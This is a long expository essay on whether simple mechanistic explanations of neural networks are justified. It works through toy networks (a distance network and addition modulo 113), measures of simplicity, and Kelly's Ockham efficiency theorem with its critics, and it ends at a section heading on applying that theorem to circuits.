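# When Simple Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks Hold, and When Behaviour Resists Simple Description

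## Mechanistic explanations, levels of description and measures of simplicity

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights through a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The resulting network may translate languages or write code without anyone knowing how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its mechanistic explanations describe, step by step, how a network's internal parts produce its output, and other researchers can test them by changing those parts.

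Two researchers can run the same experiments on the same network and arrive at different mechanistic explanations that both fit all the evidence so far. Ockham's razor is the principle that they should prefer the simpler one. Whether that is good advice for neural networks depends on what "simple" means and on whether the network in question has a simple explanation.

### A network small enough to read

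A network with two internal units, P and Q, can compute the distance between two numbers, x and y. P computes x − y, Q computes y − x, and each replaces a negative result with zero, a standard operation in neural networks. The output is the sum of P and Q. Everything the network does is determined by six weights, the multipliers on its connections: 1 and −1 going into P, −1 and 1 going into Q, and 1 and 1 going from the two units to the output.

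A unit's activation is its value for a particular input. For x = 5 and y = 2, P is 3, Q is 0 and the output is 3. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next.

P also represents how far x exceeds y. Researchers call a property that a network represents in its activations a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires that the activation track the property and that changing the activation change the behaviour that goes with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people use "feature" both for the property and for the piece of the network that carries it, which causes some confusion. It is clearer to use "feature" for the property and "unit" or "direction" for the carrier.

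Features are called directions because they often do not line up with single units. Two units can represent three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane, say (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the feature's matching coordinate. When only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, which become zero in the step that replaces negatives with zero. The scheme works as long as features rarely occur together, because when the first two are both present, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1.

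Representing more features than there are units in this way is called superposition. The first unit now responds to all three features, so it has no single meaning. Units with several unrelated meanings are common in real networks, but it is less certain that superposition is the reason. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models (networks that predict the next piece of a text), partly because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such units can arise even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own.

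In the distance network, when x is larger than y, Q is zero, so P and its three connections alone produce the output. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour, so P with its connections is the circuit for inputs where x is larger. Researchers check this by intervening on the network. Ablation means removing a part, for instance by setting its activation to zero. On the input (5, 2), ablating Q leaves the answer at 3, while ablating P changes it to 0. Patching means copying an activation from one run into another. P is 8 on the input (9, 1), and copying that value into a run on (2, 5), where Q is 3, makes the output 11.

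No two of those inputs are 11 apart, and without the intervention the network would never return 11 for (2, 5). But anyone who knows that the output adds two one-sided differences would have expected 11. Interventions like this are informative because they put the network into states that ordinary inputs never produce.

A rival account of the same network, "find the larger number, find the smaller number, subtract," gives the right output for every pair of numbers but is wrong about how the network works. If it were right, an intermediate stage would hold 5 and 2 when the input is (5, 2). Instead, the two units hold 3 and 0, as they do for (105, 102), so the larger number cannot be recovered from them.

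Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what a network does. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs agree, while mechanistic faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to agree. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the second kind explanatory faithfulness and defines it layer by layer. Over some range of inputs, the activations that the explanation implies at each layer should closely match the network's. The rival account, "larger minus smaller", shows why the distinction is needed, because its outputs match the network's perfectly but its intermediate steps fail to match at the first layer.

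They also set four conditions, none of which is simplicity, that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic. It must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that are really in the network, give a causal chain without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false.

### Levels of description

One can describe the distance network at several grains, and every description in the table below is correct.

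| Level | The distance network at this level | Nearest of Marr's levels |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 | Implementation |
| Features | Excess of x over y; excess of y over x | Disputed |
| Circuits | P handles inputs where x is larger, Q the others | Disputed |
| Algorithm | Take both differences, set the negative one to zero, add | Algorithmic |
| Behaviour | Returns the distance between x and y | Computational |

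The last column refers to David Marr, a neuroscientist who proposed in 1982 that anything that processes information can be understood at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. In Marr's example of a cash register, the order of the shopping should not affect the total, so the problem is addition. The algorithmic level covers the representations and the procedure, and the implementation level covers how a physical system carries out the procedure.

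Interpretability researchers like Marr's levels but disagree on how to apply them. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put circuits at the implementation level, by analogy with neuroscience, where a circuit is a piece of tissue. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the implementation level is only the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them. Almost nothing is left to learn about it, since anyone with the weights can inspect every number to any precision, so interpretability must be looking for something at a higher level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the levels in a third way. It calls a shared solution "computational-level" although the solution is a procedure, which Marr's scheme would seem to put at the algorithmic level. It is safer to state the level of detail directly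 than to rely on Marr's labels.

The disagreement matters because a network can be simple at one level and complex at another. We could replace P with a thousand units, each computing an arbitrary positive multiple of x − y, and choose the outgoing weights so that their contributions still add up to x − y when x is larger. If we did the same for Q, the network would have 6,000 weights with no visible pattern, but "returns the distance between x and y" would still be an accurate description. Something like this happens in trained networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that networks with different circuits for the same arithmetic task share one abstract procedure.

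A cipher can have a simple mechanism but behaviour that is hard to describe. It may be a page of code with every step easy to follow, yet its outputs show no pattern that anyone can describe without running the code.

A language model's behaviour can be harder to describe than the task it is given. "Count the letters in this list" describes a task in one line. Ku and colleagues recount an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got the count right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29. The likely reason is that "30" appears more often in text, and GPT-4 learned from predicting text. An accurate description of its behaviour must therefore include how common each answer is, even though the ideal solution and the training objective are both simple.

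Williams and colleagues argue that no single level is the real one. In biology, they say, mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron firing is a single step in one explanation and a system of ion channels in another, and which explanation matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that a well-trained network has a unique ideal explanation. They argue that it would be a kind of miracle for a network to predict new data so well if its insides did not match real structure in the data. That seems a fair reason to expect some structure inside the network, but a weaker reason to expect only one correct account of it, and the five rows of the table above do not contradict each other.

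### The complete account that explains nothing

We can explain any network's output on a given input by writing down every multiplication, sum and activation, from the first layer to the last. In the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this trace the straightforward explanation. It is completely accurate, because it is a formal proof that the input leads to the output. It meets all four conditions for a mechanistic explanation, and it is faithful in both senses because its intermediate steps are the network's own.

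It is also useless, because the trace of a single word in a large language model runs to billions of operations, and the reader learns nothing from one sentence's trace about the next sentence. The trace is no shorter than the network it came from. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) makes the same objection to listing a network's matrices. The list is a complete description, but an algorithm should be a succinct description of the programs that carry it out, and the list is not succinct. Faithfulness therefore cannot be the only standard, since the trace would always be the best explanation by that standard.

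Compression is missing, and addition modulo 113 illustrates what that means. The operation adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. Researchers often study small networks that do sums like these because they can check every input, in this case 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers.

One way to explain such a network is to print the table of all its answers. Each entry is one of 113 values and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82, bits to record, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. The order of the two numbers makes no difference, so 6,441 entries (about 44,000 bits) are enough. Each row is also the row above it shifted by one place, so the table can be reduced to one row of 113 entries (about 770 bits) plus an instruction to shift. The rule itself, written in Python as `(a+b)%113`, takes nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits each.

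Each shortening came from a regularity in the table, and knowing that regularity is a good part of what people mean by understanding the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build on this link between understanding and compression, with the caveat that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Good explanations are short in a form that a person can use. A short explanation also requires the table to have some regularity. Most ways of filling in a table of 12,769 entries have none, and the resulting tables can't be described in much less space than they already take up.

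### Three measures of simplicity

"Shorter" sounds like a single idea, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate three measures that people run together.

The first, which they call parsimony, is the number of entities that an explanation posits. This is the traditional form of Ockham's razor.

Description length, or conciseness, is the number of bits it takes to state the explanation in a fixed language. It is written |E|_B, where E is the explanation and B is the background theory the reader already has. The length depends on B, which is easy to overlook. The 72 bits above are for a reader who knows Python, in which the percent sign means "remainder after division", and a reader without that sign needs a longer rule.

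Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The choice of language matters less here. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) states the standard result that no computable way of measuring description length gives a length shorter by more than an additive constant. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages, and it does not grow with the object. The drawback of this generality is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. Finding a short program proves that an object is simple, but failing to find one does little to show that the object is complex.

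The three measures can each rank the same pair of explanations differently. One such pair is the printed table and the rule, as explanations of a network that adds modulo 113.

| Measure | Printed table | Rule | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of entities | 1 (a lookup table) | 3 (add, compare, subtract) | Table |
| Description length | About 87,000 bits | 72 bits | Rule |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Short, since the rule generates the table | Short | Roughly a tie |

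The two explanations tie on Kolmogorov complexity because it is the length of the shortest program that could produce the explanation, and a short program can print the whole lookup table. The measure therefore shows that there is something simple to find, but an explanation scores no better for having found it. The score in the first row depends on what counts as an entity. If each entry of the lookup table counts as one, the score changes from 1 against 3 to 12,769 against 3. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and that a count treats a very complicated thing and a very simple thing as equals.

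The conflict also arises outside toy cases, for example with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. Suppose one dictionary has about a million entries and describes an activation with one of them, while another has 16 entries and needs three. The first description is simpler if we count the entries used. But picking one entry out of a million takes about 20 bits and picking three out of 16 takes 12, so the second is simpler by description length, even before counting the bits needed to write down the million entries.

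It is also unclear which part of an explanation should be short, since an explanation can have a few complicated parts or many simple parts with complicated wiring. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the 67 million weights of a language model into components. They want as few components as possible to matter on any one input, and each component to involve as little machinery as possible, but a method can satisfy one of these aims at the expense of the other. They ask what kind of description should be the short one, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

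*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes adding the complexity of the diagram of parts to the effort of interpreting each part, and argues that minimising the diagram's complexity usually keeps that effort low. One premise of this argument is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in an intelligent system's behaviour. They gave no arguments for it, so minimising the diagram alone is a shortcut that rests on a working assumption for now.

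A network's weights, together with the fixed procedure for running it, are a program for its behaviour, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the behaviour cannot exceed that of the weights by more than a constant. The behaviour can be much simpler than the weights, as in the 6,000-weight distance network. The cipher also satisfies this bound. Its outputs look patternless, but the page of code is still a short description of them, even though finding the outputs requires running it.

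### Trading accuracy for length

So far the short explanation has also been the accurate one, but usually one has to choose between brevity and accuracy. Here are four descriptions of the modulo-113 table, from shortest to longest.

| Description | Length | Entries it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| `0` | 8 bits | 0.9% |
| `a+b` | 24 bits | 50.4% |
| `(a+b)%113` | 72 bits | 100% |
| The printed table | About 87,000 bits | 100% |

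Each of the first three is worth considering, because doing better on one column means doing worse on the other. The printed table is not, since the rule matches its accuracy for less than a thousandth of the length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a good explanation should sit on this frontier, where no rival is both shorter and more accurate. They also give a formula that combines the two. With Acc(E) for the probability that an explanation gives to the observations, and k(E) for its complexity, the score is

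hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

and they call an explanation "hard to vary" when no small edit raises the score. The phrase comes from the physicist David Deutsch, and the example shows the intuition behind it. Change the last digit of the rule, from 113 to 112, and the share of correct entries falls from 100% to just under 50%. Change one entry of the printed table and a single answer goes wrong. Every character of the rule matters, and almost nothing in the table does.

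Trained networks also make mistakes, and describing them takes extra bits. Suppose a network gets 100 of the 12,769 sums wrong, in no particular pattern. The rule alone describes the network with 99.2% accuracy in 72 bits. A perfect description must also list the exceptions, each of which takes about 20 bits (nearly 14 to identify the sum and about 7 to give the wrong answer). The last 0.8% therefore takes roughly 2,000 extra bits. Past about 4,250 mistakes, a third of the table, a list of exceptions encoded this way is longer than the table itself, so using the rule no longer shortens the description.

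Whether the last 0.8% justifies 2,000 bits depends on the use. The rule may be enough for somebody who wants to steer the network's behaviour, but somebody who has to guarantee that it never errs on a certain input cannot ignore the exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that somebody also has to choose how to measure precision. A claim that a network "has a simple explanation" is therefore incomplete without a level of description, a measure of simplicity and the amount of error its author will accept.

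We can now ask whether a short, accurate account of a given network exists, and how anyone would know. For addition modulo 113, the first question is easy because whoever set the task already knew the rule. Even there, a network that gets every sum right might do so in some other way, just as the distance network never computes the larger number. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows the rule in advance, and a long search that finds nothing could mean either that no short account exists or that people have searched at the wrong level.

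## The theorem that preferring simpler theories avoids needless reversals

When several explanations of a network fit the evidence, researchers still have to choose one to work with, and most would choose the simplest. Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks this is good advice that people usually defend with bad arguments. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right on some days, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. The preference likewise favours the simple theory whether the truth is simple or complex, so it is unclear how it could help anyone find the truth.

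### The usual defences

People often defend simple theories by saying that they explain more and are easier to test. Kelly calls this wishful thinking, because a complex truth would not have those virtues.

Bayesians give every theory a probability before they see the data and update it as data arrive. If they start by giving simple theories high probabilities, simple theories will tend to end up more probable, but somebody who favoured complex theories could defend that preference in the same way. A subtler version gives a simple theory and a complex one a probability of 1/2 each, which appears to favour neither. If the complex theory has ten possible settings that share its probability equally, each setting gets 1/20. If the data then fit the simple theory and exactly one of the ten settings, the simple theory becomes ten times as probable as its rival, about 91% against 9%. Kelly objects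 that the starting probabilities already favoured the simple theory over each individual setting. Had all eleven possibilities started at 1/11, the simple theory and the surviving setting would have ended up equally probable.

The best reply is that everyone starts with some beliefs. Tom Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes a tradition in which philosophers of science gave up looking for an ultimate justification of our starting beliefs and instead ask how to improve them as data come in. This is a reasonable defence of having starting beliefs, but it equally defends starting beliefs that favour complex theories.

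Another defence appeals to description length. A good theory compresses the data, so the best theory is the one that minimises the combined length, in bits, of the theory and the compressed data. This length depends on the language, but changing the language alters it by at most a constant. Kelly answers that the constant can be as large as we like, so somebody who dislikes a ranking of theories can look for a language that reverses it. The length also depends on how instruments record the data. If an instrument records green as 0 and blue as 1, an unbroken run of green is a string of zeros, which compresses well. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colours "grue" (green up to some date and blue afterwards) and "bleen" (blue up to that date and green afterwards). An instrument that recorded grue and bleen would turn the same run of green into a string that changes partway through.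 Sterkenburg notes that more refined versions of the approach measure the complexity of a whole family of theories, which is more robust. This partly answers the objection about language, but it doesn't provide a measure for a single explanation.

Statisticians have a stronger argument, which is that a flexible theory with many adjustable numbers tends to fit the noise in a small sample and then predict new data badly. This is called overfitting. Kelly accepts this but thinks it answers a different question, because a simpler, false theory might predict better from a small sample even if we knew the true, complex one. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, add that a theory can predict well and still fail once somebody intervenes. The number of ashtrays in a region may predict its cancer rate very well, but it is a poor guide to what banning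 ashtrays would do. They also find Ockham's razor just as compelling when the data contain no noise to overfit. An obvious reply is that prediction matters too. Sterkenburg concedes these criticisms but says that they concern the scope of statistical learning theory and do not show that its arguments fail within that scope.

The last defence is that investigators who prefer simple theories will eventually reach the truth, because the data will refute every theory that is too simple. This doesn't favour simplicity, since investigators with almost any other preference will also reach the truth if they are willing to change their minds. Kelly compares the argument to saying that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the sequel to Sterkenburg's earlier paper, gives a partial reply. In some statistical problems,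 a method that picks the best-fitting rule from a very rich collection may never converge, and adding a penalty for complexity fixes this. However, the fix works for any of the many ways of dividing the collection into simpler and more complex parts, so convergence still doesn't determine which theories to count as simple.

Kelly therefore looks for a way that preferring simpler theories could help that is weaker than pointing at the truth but stronger than getting there eventually. He compares it to a local resident who directs every lost driver to the motorway without knowing where any of them lives. The advice still helps them all, because a driver who ignores it is liable to end up on a mountain track, turn round and drive back past her.

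### Effects and forced paths

A reversal, the scientific equivalent of the driver's U-turn, occurs when an investigator gives up a theory they had adopted. The term in the formal literature is "retraction". Moving from a theory to "I don't know" counts as a reversal, but moving from "I don't know" to a theory does not.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson build their theorem from what they call effects, which may take arbitrarily long to appear in the data but never disappear once they have. Suppose an investigator wants to find the degree of a polynomial law from measurements with some margin of error. The law may be constant (a flat line), linear (a sloping line), quadratic (with an x² term) or cubic (with an x³ term). The three possible effects are that the data rule out every constant law, then every linear law, then every quadratic law.

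Any of these can be slow to appear. For example, the curve y = x + 0.001x² stays within 0.000125 of a straight line for all x between 0 and 1. An investigator whose measurements are accurate to 0.001 will take it for a straight line until better instruments are available.

Each theory corresponds to a set of effects. The constant law implies none of the three, the linear law implies the first, the quadratic law the first two, and the cubic law all three. Other questions have other kinds of effects. If a physicist wants to know which quantities particle reactions conserve, an effect is a reaction that violates one of the proposed conservation laws.

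We can picture the data as coming from an opponent, "nature", who decides when each effect appears but may never show anything false. Nature can wait until the investigator settles on "constant", reveal the first effect, wait for "linear", reveal the second, and so on, because data from a constant law never rule out a linear law with a very small slope. Nature cannot force a change back from "linear" to "constant" in the same way, because once the data have refuted a constant law, further data never make it possible again.

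The complexity of a theory is the number of steps in the longest path of this kind that leads to it. Writing e for the data so far and T for the theory,

c_e(T) = (number of theories on the longest path to T) − 1.

Before any effects appear, the constant law has complexity 0 and the cubic law has complexity 3. Once the data rule out constant laws, the linear law has complexity 0 and the cubic law has complexity 2.

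Ockham's razor then becomes the rule that an investigator may name a theory only if it is the only one with complexity 0, and must otherwise suspend judgement. A companion rule, stalwartness, requires an investigator who has named the simplest theory to keep it while it remains uniquely simplest. Neither rule sets a deadline for naming a theory, so an investigator can wait as long as they like, provided they don't wait forever.

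Suspending judgement matters when theories are equally simple. Kelly imagines a machine that emits two types of particle and has so far emitted two of each. The investigator hears another particle rattling inside but can't yet see its type. The theories "three and two" and "two and three" are now tied for simplicity, and an investigator who guesses between them risks a reversal that waiting would avoid.

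### The theorem and its proof

To compare methods, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson group possible worlds by how complex the truth is, and look at the largest number of reversals each method could make in each group. A method is efficient if its worst case in every group is at least as good as that of any other method that converges to the truth. It is beaten if some convergent rival has a strictly better worst case in every group. Both comparisons start from the present, so they include only rivals that gave the same answers in the past.

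The theorem has these conditions:

- Each theory corresponds to exactly one set of effects, and every set is finite.
- The question has no "short" paths. A path is short if nobody can extend it or add steps to it, although the question has a longer path elsewhere.
- The method converges to the truth in every world that the question allows.
- The method never names a theory that the data have already refuted.

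Under these conditions, always following Ockham's razor and stalwartness is necessary and sufficient for a method to be always efficient, and also for no rival ever to beat it.

A small example shows why the theorem needs the condition about short paths. Suppose theories A and B are equally simple, and no later theory could replace A, but C could replace B. Somebody who names B too early breaks the rule. If C is true, they make one reversal, from B to C. An investigator who waited would also make one reversal at worst. The early guess therefore doesn't raise the worst case in that group of worlds, so no rival method does better in every group. Questions about polynomial degree have no short paths, whether or not there is a highest possible degree.

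The proof relies on the requirement that the investigator's method converge to the truth. Suppose the data keep looking constant. An investigator who never concluded "constant" would fail if the law really were constant, so anyone using a convergent method must eventually conclude it. The first effect may appear only after that, forcing a reversal. The same reasoning applies to "linear", then to "quadratic" and "cubic". So for any convergent method, there are worlds with a cubic law that force at least three reversals and, in general, worlds of complexity n that force at least n.

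An investigator who follows both rules never makes more reversals than that, because they drop a theory only when an effect has made it no longer the simplest. Each drop moves them at least one step along the path.

Now suppose that another investigator announces "cubic" at the start, before any effects have appeared.

| Data so far | Investigator who follows both rules | Investigator who starts with "cubic" |
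|---|---|---|
| No effects | Constant | Cubic |
| Still none after a long wait | Constant | Constant (1st reversal) |
| Constant laws ruled out | Linear (1st reversal) | Linear (2nd) |
| Linear laws ruled out | Quadratic (2nd) | Quadratic (3rd) |
| Quadratic laws ruled out | Cubic (3rd) | Cubic (4th) |

The second investigator returns to their first answer, "cubic", after four reversals instead of three. They were right at the beginning, but the evidence might not appear until they had given up. Returning to "cubic" at the first sign of a slope would not help, because further evidence might not appear until they had retreated to "linear". If the law is simpler, the second investigator's worst case is still one reversal more than that of the investigator who follows the rules: one instead of none for a constant law, two instead of one for a linear law, and three instead of two for a quadratic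 law.

Violating stalwartness also causes needless reversals. If an investigator drops "constant" for no reason, that is already one reversal, and later data can require a return to "constant" before they support more complex theories.

Counting reversals gives investigators a reason not to break the rules, but no reason to return to them after a violation. An investigator who has named "linear" too early will have to make the extra reversal eventually, and the total is the same whenever it happens. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson therefore also consider when reversals happen, treating earlier ones as better. On this measure, investigators should follow the rules from now on, whatever they did before. This version of the theorem needs only convergence and the absence of short paths. An earlier paper, *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (Kelly, 2007), also counts how often an investigator names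 a false theory. Counting these errors distinguishes less well between methods. In the simplest group of worlds, an investigator who follows the rules makes no errors and one who breaks them can be made to err, but in every other group the evidence can arrive late enough to make anyone's total arbitrarily large.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that randomising does not help an investigator do better here. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player who chooses at random has a better worst case than one who follows a fixed plan. An investigator who keeps tossing a coin to decide between "constant" and "I don't know" only adds to their expected reversals.

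### What does not follow

The theorem does not imply that the truth is simple, or even probably simple. Kelly and Genin (2014), in *Complexity, Ockham's Razor, and Truth*, give examples from physics where it was not. Gravitation follows a quadratic law rather than a linear one, and physicists were shocked to find that some particle processes violate parity, the symmetry between left and right.

The theorem also does not imply that simplest-first does better every time. If one investigator says "cubic" and all three effects appear the next day, she has nothing to reverse, while an investigator who had said "constant" does. The theorem only concerns the worst case within each group of worlds. The groups are necessary because, if the degree of the polynomial has no upper limit, the number of reversals in the worst case across all worlds is unlimited for every method. Computer scientists group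 problems by input length for a similar reason when they compare the speed of algorithms.

Simplicity in this sense also depends on the question. If we ask for the degree of a law, "constant" is the simplest answer at first, and the first sign of a slope forces a reversal. If we only ask whether the law is a straight line, flat or sloping, "yes" is the simplest answer until the data rule out every straight line, so a slope doesn't force a reversal. Kelly sees this dependence as an advantage, partly because it matches how statisticians treat a precise hypothesis as the default until data count against it. It also removes the difficulty with grue, because relabelling green and blue as grue and bleen changes the description of the data but not which theories the data can refute.

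This dependence on the question has a drawback, which came up in the comments on a forum post about the theorem, *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*. Suppose a machine has emitted one particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. If we ask how many particles it will emit in total, and know only that the number is finite, Kelly's rule does not let us predict another particle in ten seconds' time. The post's author replied that we could instead ask whether the machine always emits a particle every ten seconds. "Always" is then the simplest answer, because a single gap would refute it, so we can predict the next particle. But this works only because someone chose a suitable question. An investigator who may choose the question after seeing the data can make many different theories come out simplest, so the question has to be chosen beforehand.

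In his notebook entry *Occam's Razor*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi is sympathetic to the project but finds some of its definitions, including those of "complexity" and "faster", less than compelling. He expects that these problems can be solved.

### Whether nature is an opponent

The commenter who brought up the ten-second machine also complained that the game seems designed to favour Ockham's razor. In the game, evidence against a theory appears only after scientists have committed to it, which is not usually the case in real research.

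The complaint has some force. Suppose an investigator has good reason to think that the law is cubic with probability 90% and constant with probability 10%, and that any effects will appear one at a time over the next year. If they announced "cubic" and waited until the year ended, they would make one reversal if the law is constant and none if it is cubic, for an average of 0.1. If they instead started with "constant" and named each new simplest theory as it emerged, they would make three reversals if the law is cubic and none if it is constant, for an average of 2.7. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst case rather than the average. But somebody with reliable information of this kind should probably use it and ignore the worst case.

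Kelly replies that the argument is meant for people without such information. A worst-case argument treats every world alike, whereas an average requires probabilities for the different worlds, and choosing those probabilities brings back the circularity that he criticised in the Bayesian defence.

The worst case can also arise without an opponent holding effects back, because small effects take more data to detect. Kelly gives a statistical example, which lies outside the theorem itself, of deciding how many of two averages differ from zero when their true values are 0.05 and 0.005. A standard method with a penalty for complexity favours "neither" at about 200 observations, switches to "one" at about 30,000, and reaches "both" only after millions. It goes through the theories in order of complexity, as in the theorem, and the second effect appears later only because it is ten times smaller.

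### Whether to rely on the simplest theory

Simon Fitzpatrick, a philosopher at John Carroll University, raises a more serious objection in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (2013). He accepts that the strategy makes sense but denies that it gives us any reason to be confident in the theory we end up with.

Every emerald seen so far has been green, which fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", meaning green until 2050 and blue afterwards. Investigators who start with "green" make at most one reversal, when the first blue emerald turns up. Those who start with "grue" may have to make two, one if emeralds are still green after 2050 and another if blue ones turn up later. The argument therefore favours starting with "green", but it gives us no reason to expect that the next emerald after 2050 will be green.

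This hardly matters for emeralds, but it does for aircraft. For any well-tested theory of aerodynamics, we can invent a variant that fits all past flights and predicts that planes will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly says that simplicity rules out such variants. If so, Fitzpatrick argues, a justification of simplicity has to support passengers' confidence in tomorrow's flight, which has nothing to do with how often aerodynamicists may have to change their minds in the long run. The theorem gives no reason to think that the simplest theory would do better for tomorrow's flight than one picked at random from those that fit the data.

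Fitzpatrick considers two replies on Kelly's behalf. The first is that it is unfair to demand that Kelly justify confidence about unobserved events, because nobody has ever done so. Fitzpatrick agrees that nobody has, but says that an account of science that leaves out prediction has not solved the problem. The second is that a Bayesian could choose starting probabilities that lead to efficient convergence, and then use the resulting probabilities to measure confidence. Fitzpatrick answers that this would justify the probabilities as a way to reach the truth efficiently in the long run, but not as a guide to what will happen tomorrow.

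Kelly and his co-authors answer a weaker form of the objection, that avoiding reversals is merely convenient. They think a method that keeps reversing itself has a weaker connection with the truth than one that takes the most direct route available. They also think investigators have to actually believe their theories, since people who never commit to a theory never arrive at the truth. In *Simplicity and Scientific Questions*, Kelly and Genin complain that philosophers have traditionally been too strict about what can justify a belief. Fitzpatrick grants much of this, agreeing that efficiency is connected with truth and that Kelly has shown something about why it is rational to start with simple theories.

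Fitzpatrick seems to be right about prediction, though. This matters little to a researcher who is choosing which account of a network to test next, but a great deal to anyone who means to rely on that account without further tests.

### A defence based on prediction

Sterkenburg's defence, published in its final form in 2025, starts from the aim that Kelly sets aside. Sterkenburg considers a learner who uses labelled examples to choose, from a fixed collection, a rule for sorting new cases into "yes" and "no". The learner wants some assurance that a rule that did well on the examples will also do well on new cases.

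Whether this is possible depends on how flexible the collection is. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above some cutoff" can give a single number either label, but they can't label the lower of two numbers yes and the higher no, so their dimension is 1. Rules of the form "yes between two cutoffs" can label two numbers in any way, but they can't label three numbers yes, no, yes, so their dimension is 2. In both examples the dimension equals the number of adjustable cutoffs, but a family of sine curves with one adjustable number has infinite dimension.

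For a collection with VC dimension d and m examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For every rule in the collection at once, the error rate on the examples differs from the true error rate by at most

C √((d − log δ) / m),

where C is a constant. If d is infinite, no such guarantee is possible. Sterkenburg's argument follows directly: people who want the guarantee have to use a simple collection, and a simpler collection gives a better guarantee.

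Simplicity here is a property of the collection, not of the individual rules. A small collection of very complicated rules gets the same guarantee as a small collection of short ones, which was Kelly's objection to earlier arguments of this type. Sterkenburg accepts this and defends only the claim about collections. He also accepts that the guarantee is relative. The learner will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best in the collection, but the best may still be bad. A collection of one rule has dimension 0 and an excellent guarantee, but leaves nothing to learn. Prior knowledge therefore has to limit how far anyone simplifies the collection.

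Sterkenburg's sequel deals with learners who don't know enough to settle on a small collection of rules. They can arrange a large collection as a nested series, from simple to complex, and choose the rule whose error plus a penalty for complexity is lowest. This looks circular, because it works best if a good rule lies early in the series. The philosopher John Norton has argued that appeals to simplicity always stand in for specific assumptions about the subject matter.

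Sterkenburg answers that the learner has much to gain and little to lose. Suppose the learner has 10,000 examples, a confidence level of 95%, and a series of 100 collections of rules with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Compared with treating all the rules alike, using the series makes the margin of error about 44% smaller if the best rule lies in the 25th collection, and about 2% larger if it lies only in the 100th. Learners can also usually tell when they have been unlucky, because they end up with a rule from late in the series or one with many errors, and they can then choose a different series. Following the statistician Peter Grünwald, Sterkenburg calls a strategy clever or stupid rather than true or false, and says that starting simple can be clever even when the truth is complex.

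This guarantee gives some of what Fitzpatrick asks for, since it connects simplicity with how well a rule will predict. But it applies to the procedure before the data come in, so a further argument is needed to justify confidence in the particular rule the learner ends up with. It is also a worst-case bound, and often far too pessimistic. Sterkenburg leaves a difficulty from deep learning for later work: very large networks often predict well despite using enormously flexible collections of rules and no explicit penalty for complexity.

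The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones, and an intervention breaks that condition. In Kelly's example, a learned rule that predicts cancer rates from ashtrays is not guaranteed to stay accurate once somebody removes the ashtrays. Kelly's theorem does extend to causal theories, where an effect is a new correlation that implies a further causal connection, but it does not ensure that an investigator's current theory is correct.

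## Applying the argument to circuits and features

Nobody seems to have published an application of Kelly's theorem to neural networks. Trying the simplest circuit first may still be good advice, but for now it rests on an analogy that applies only where the theorem's conditions hold.

### The nearest published case

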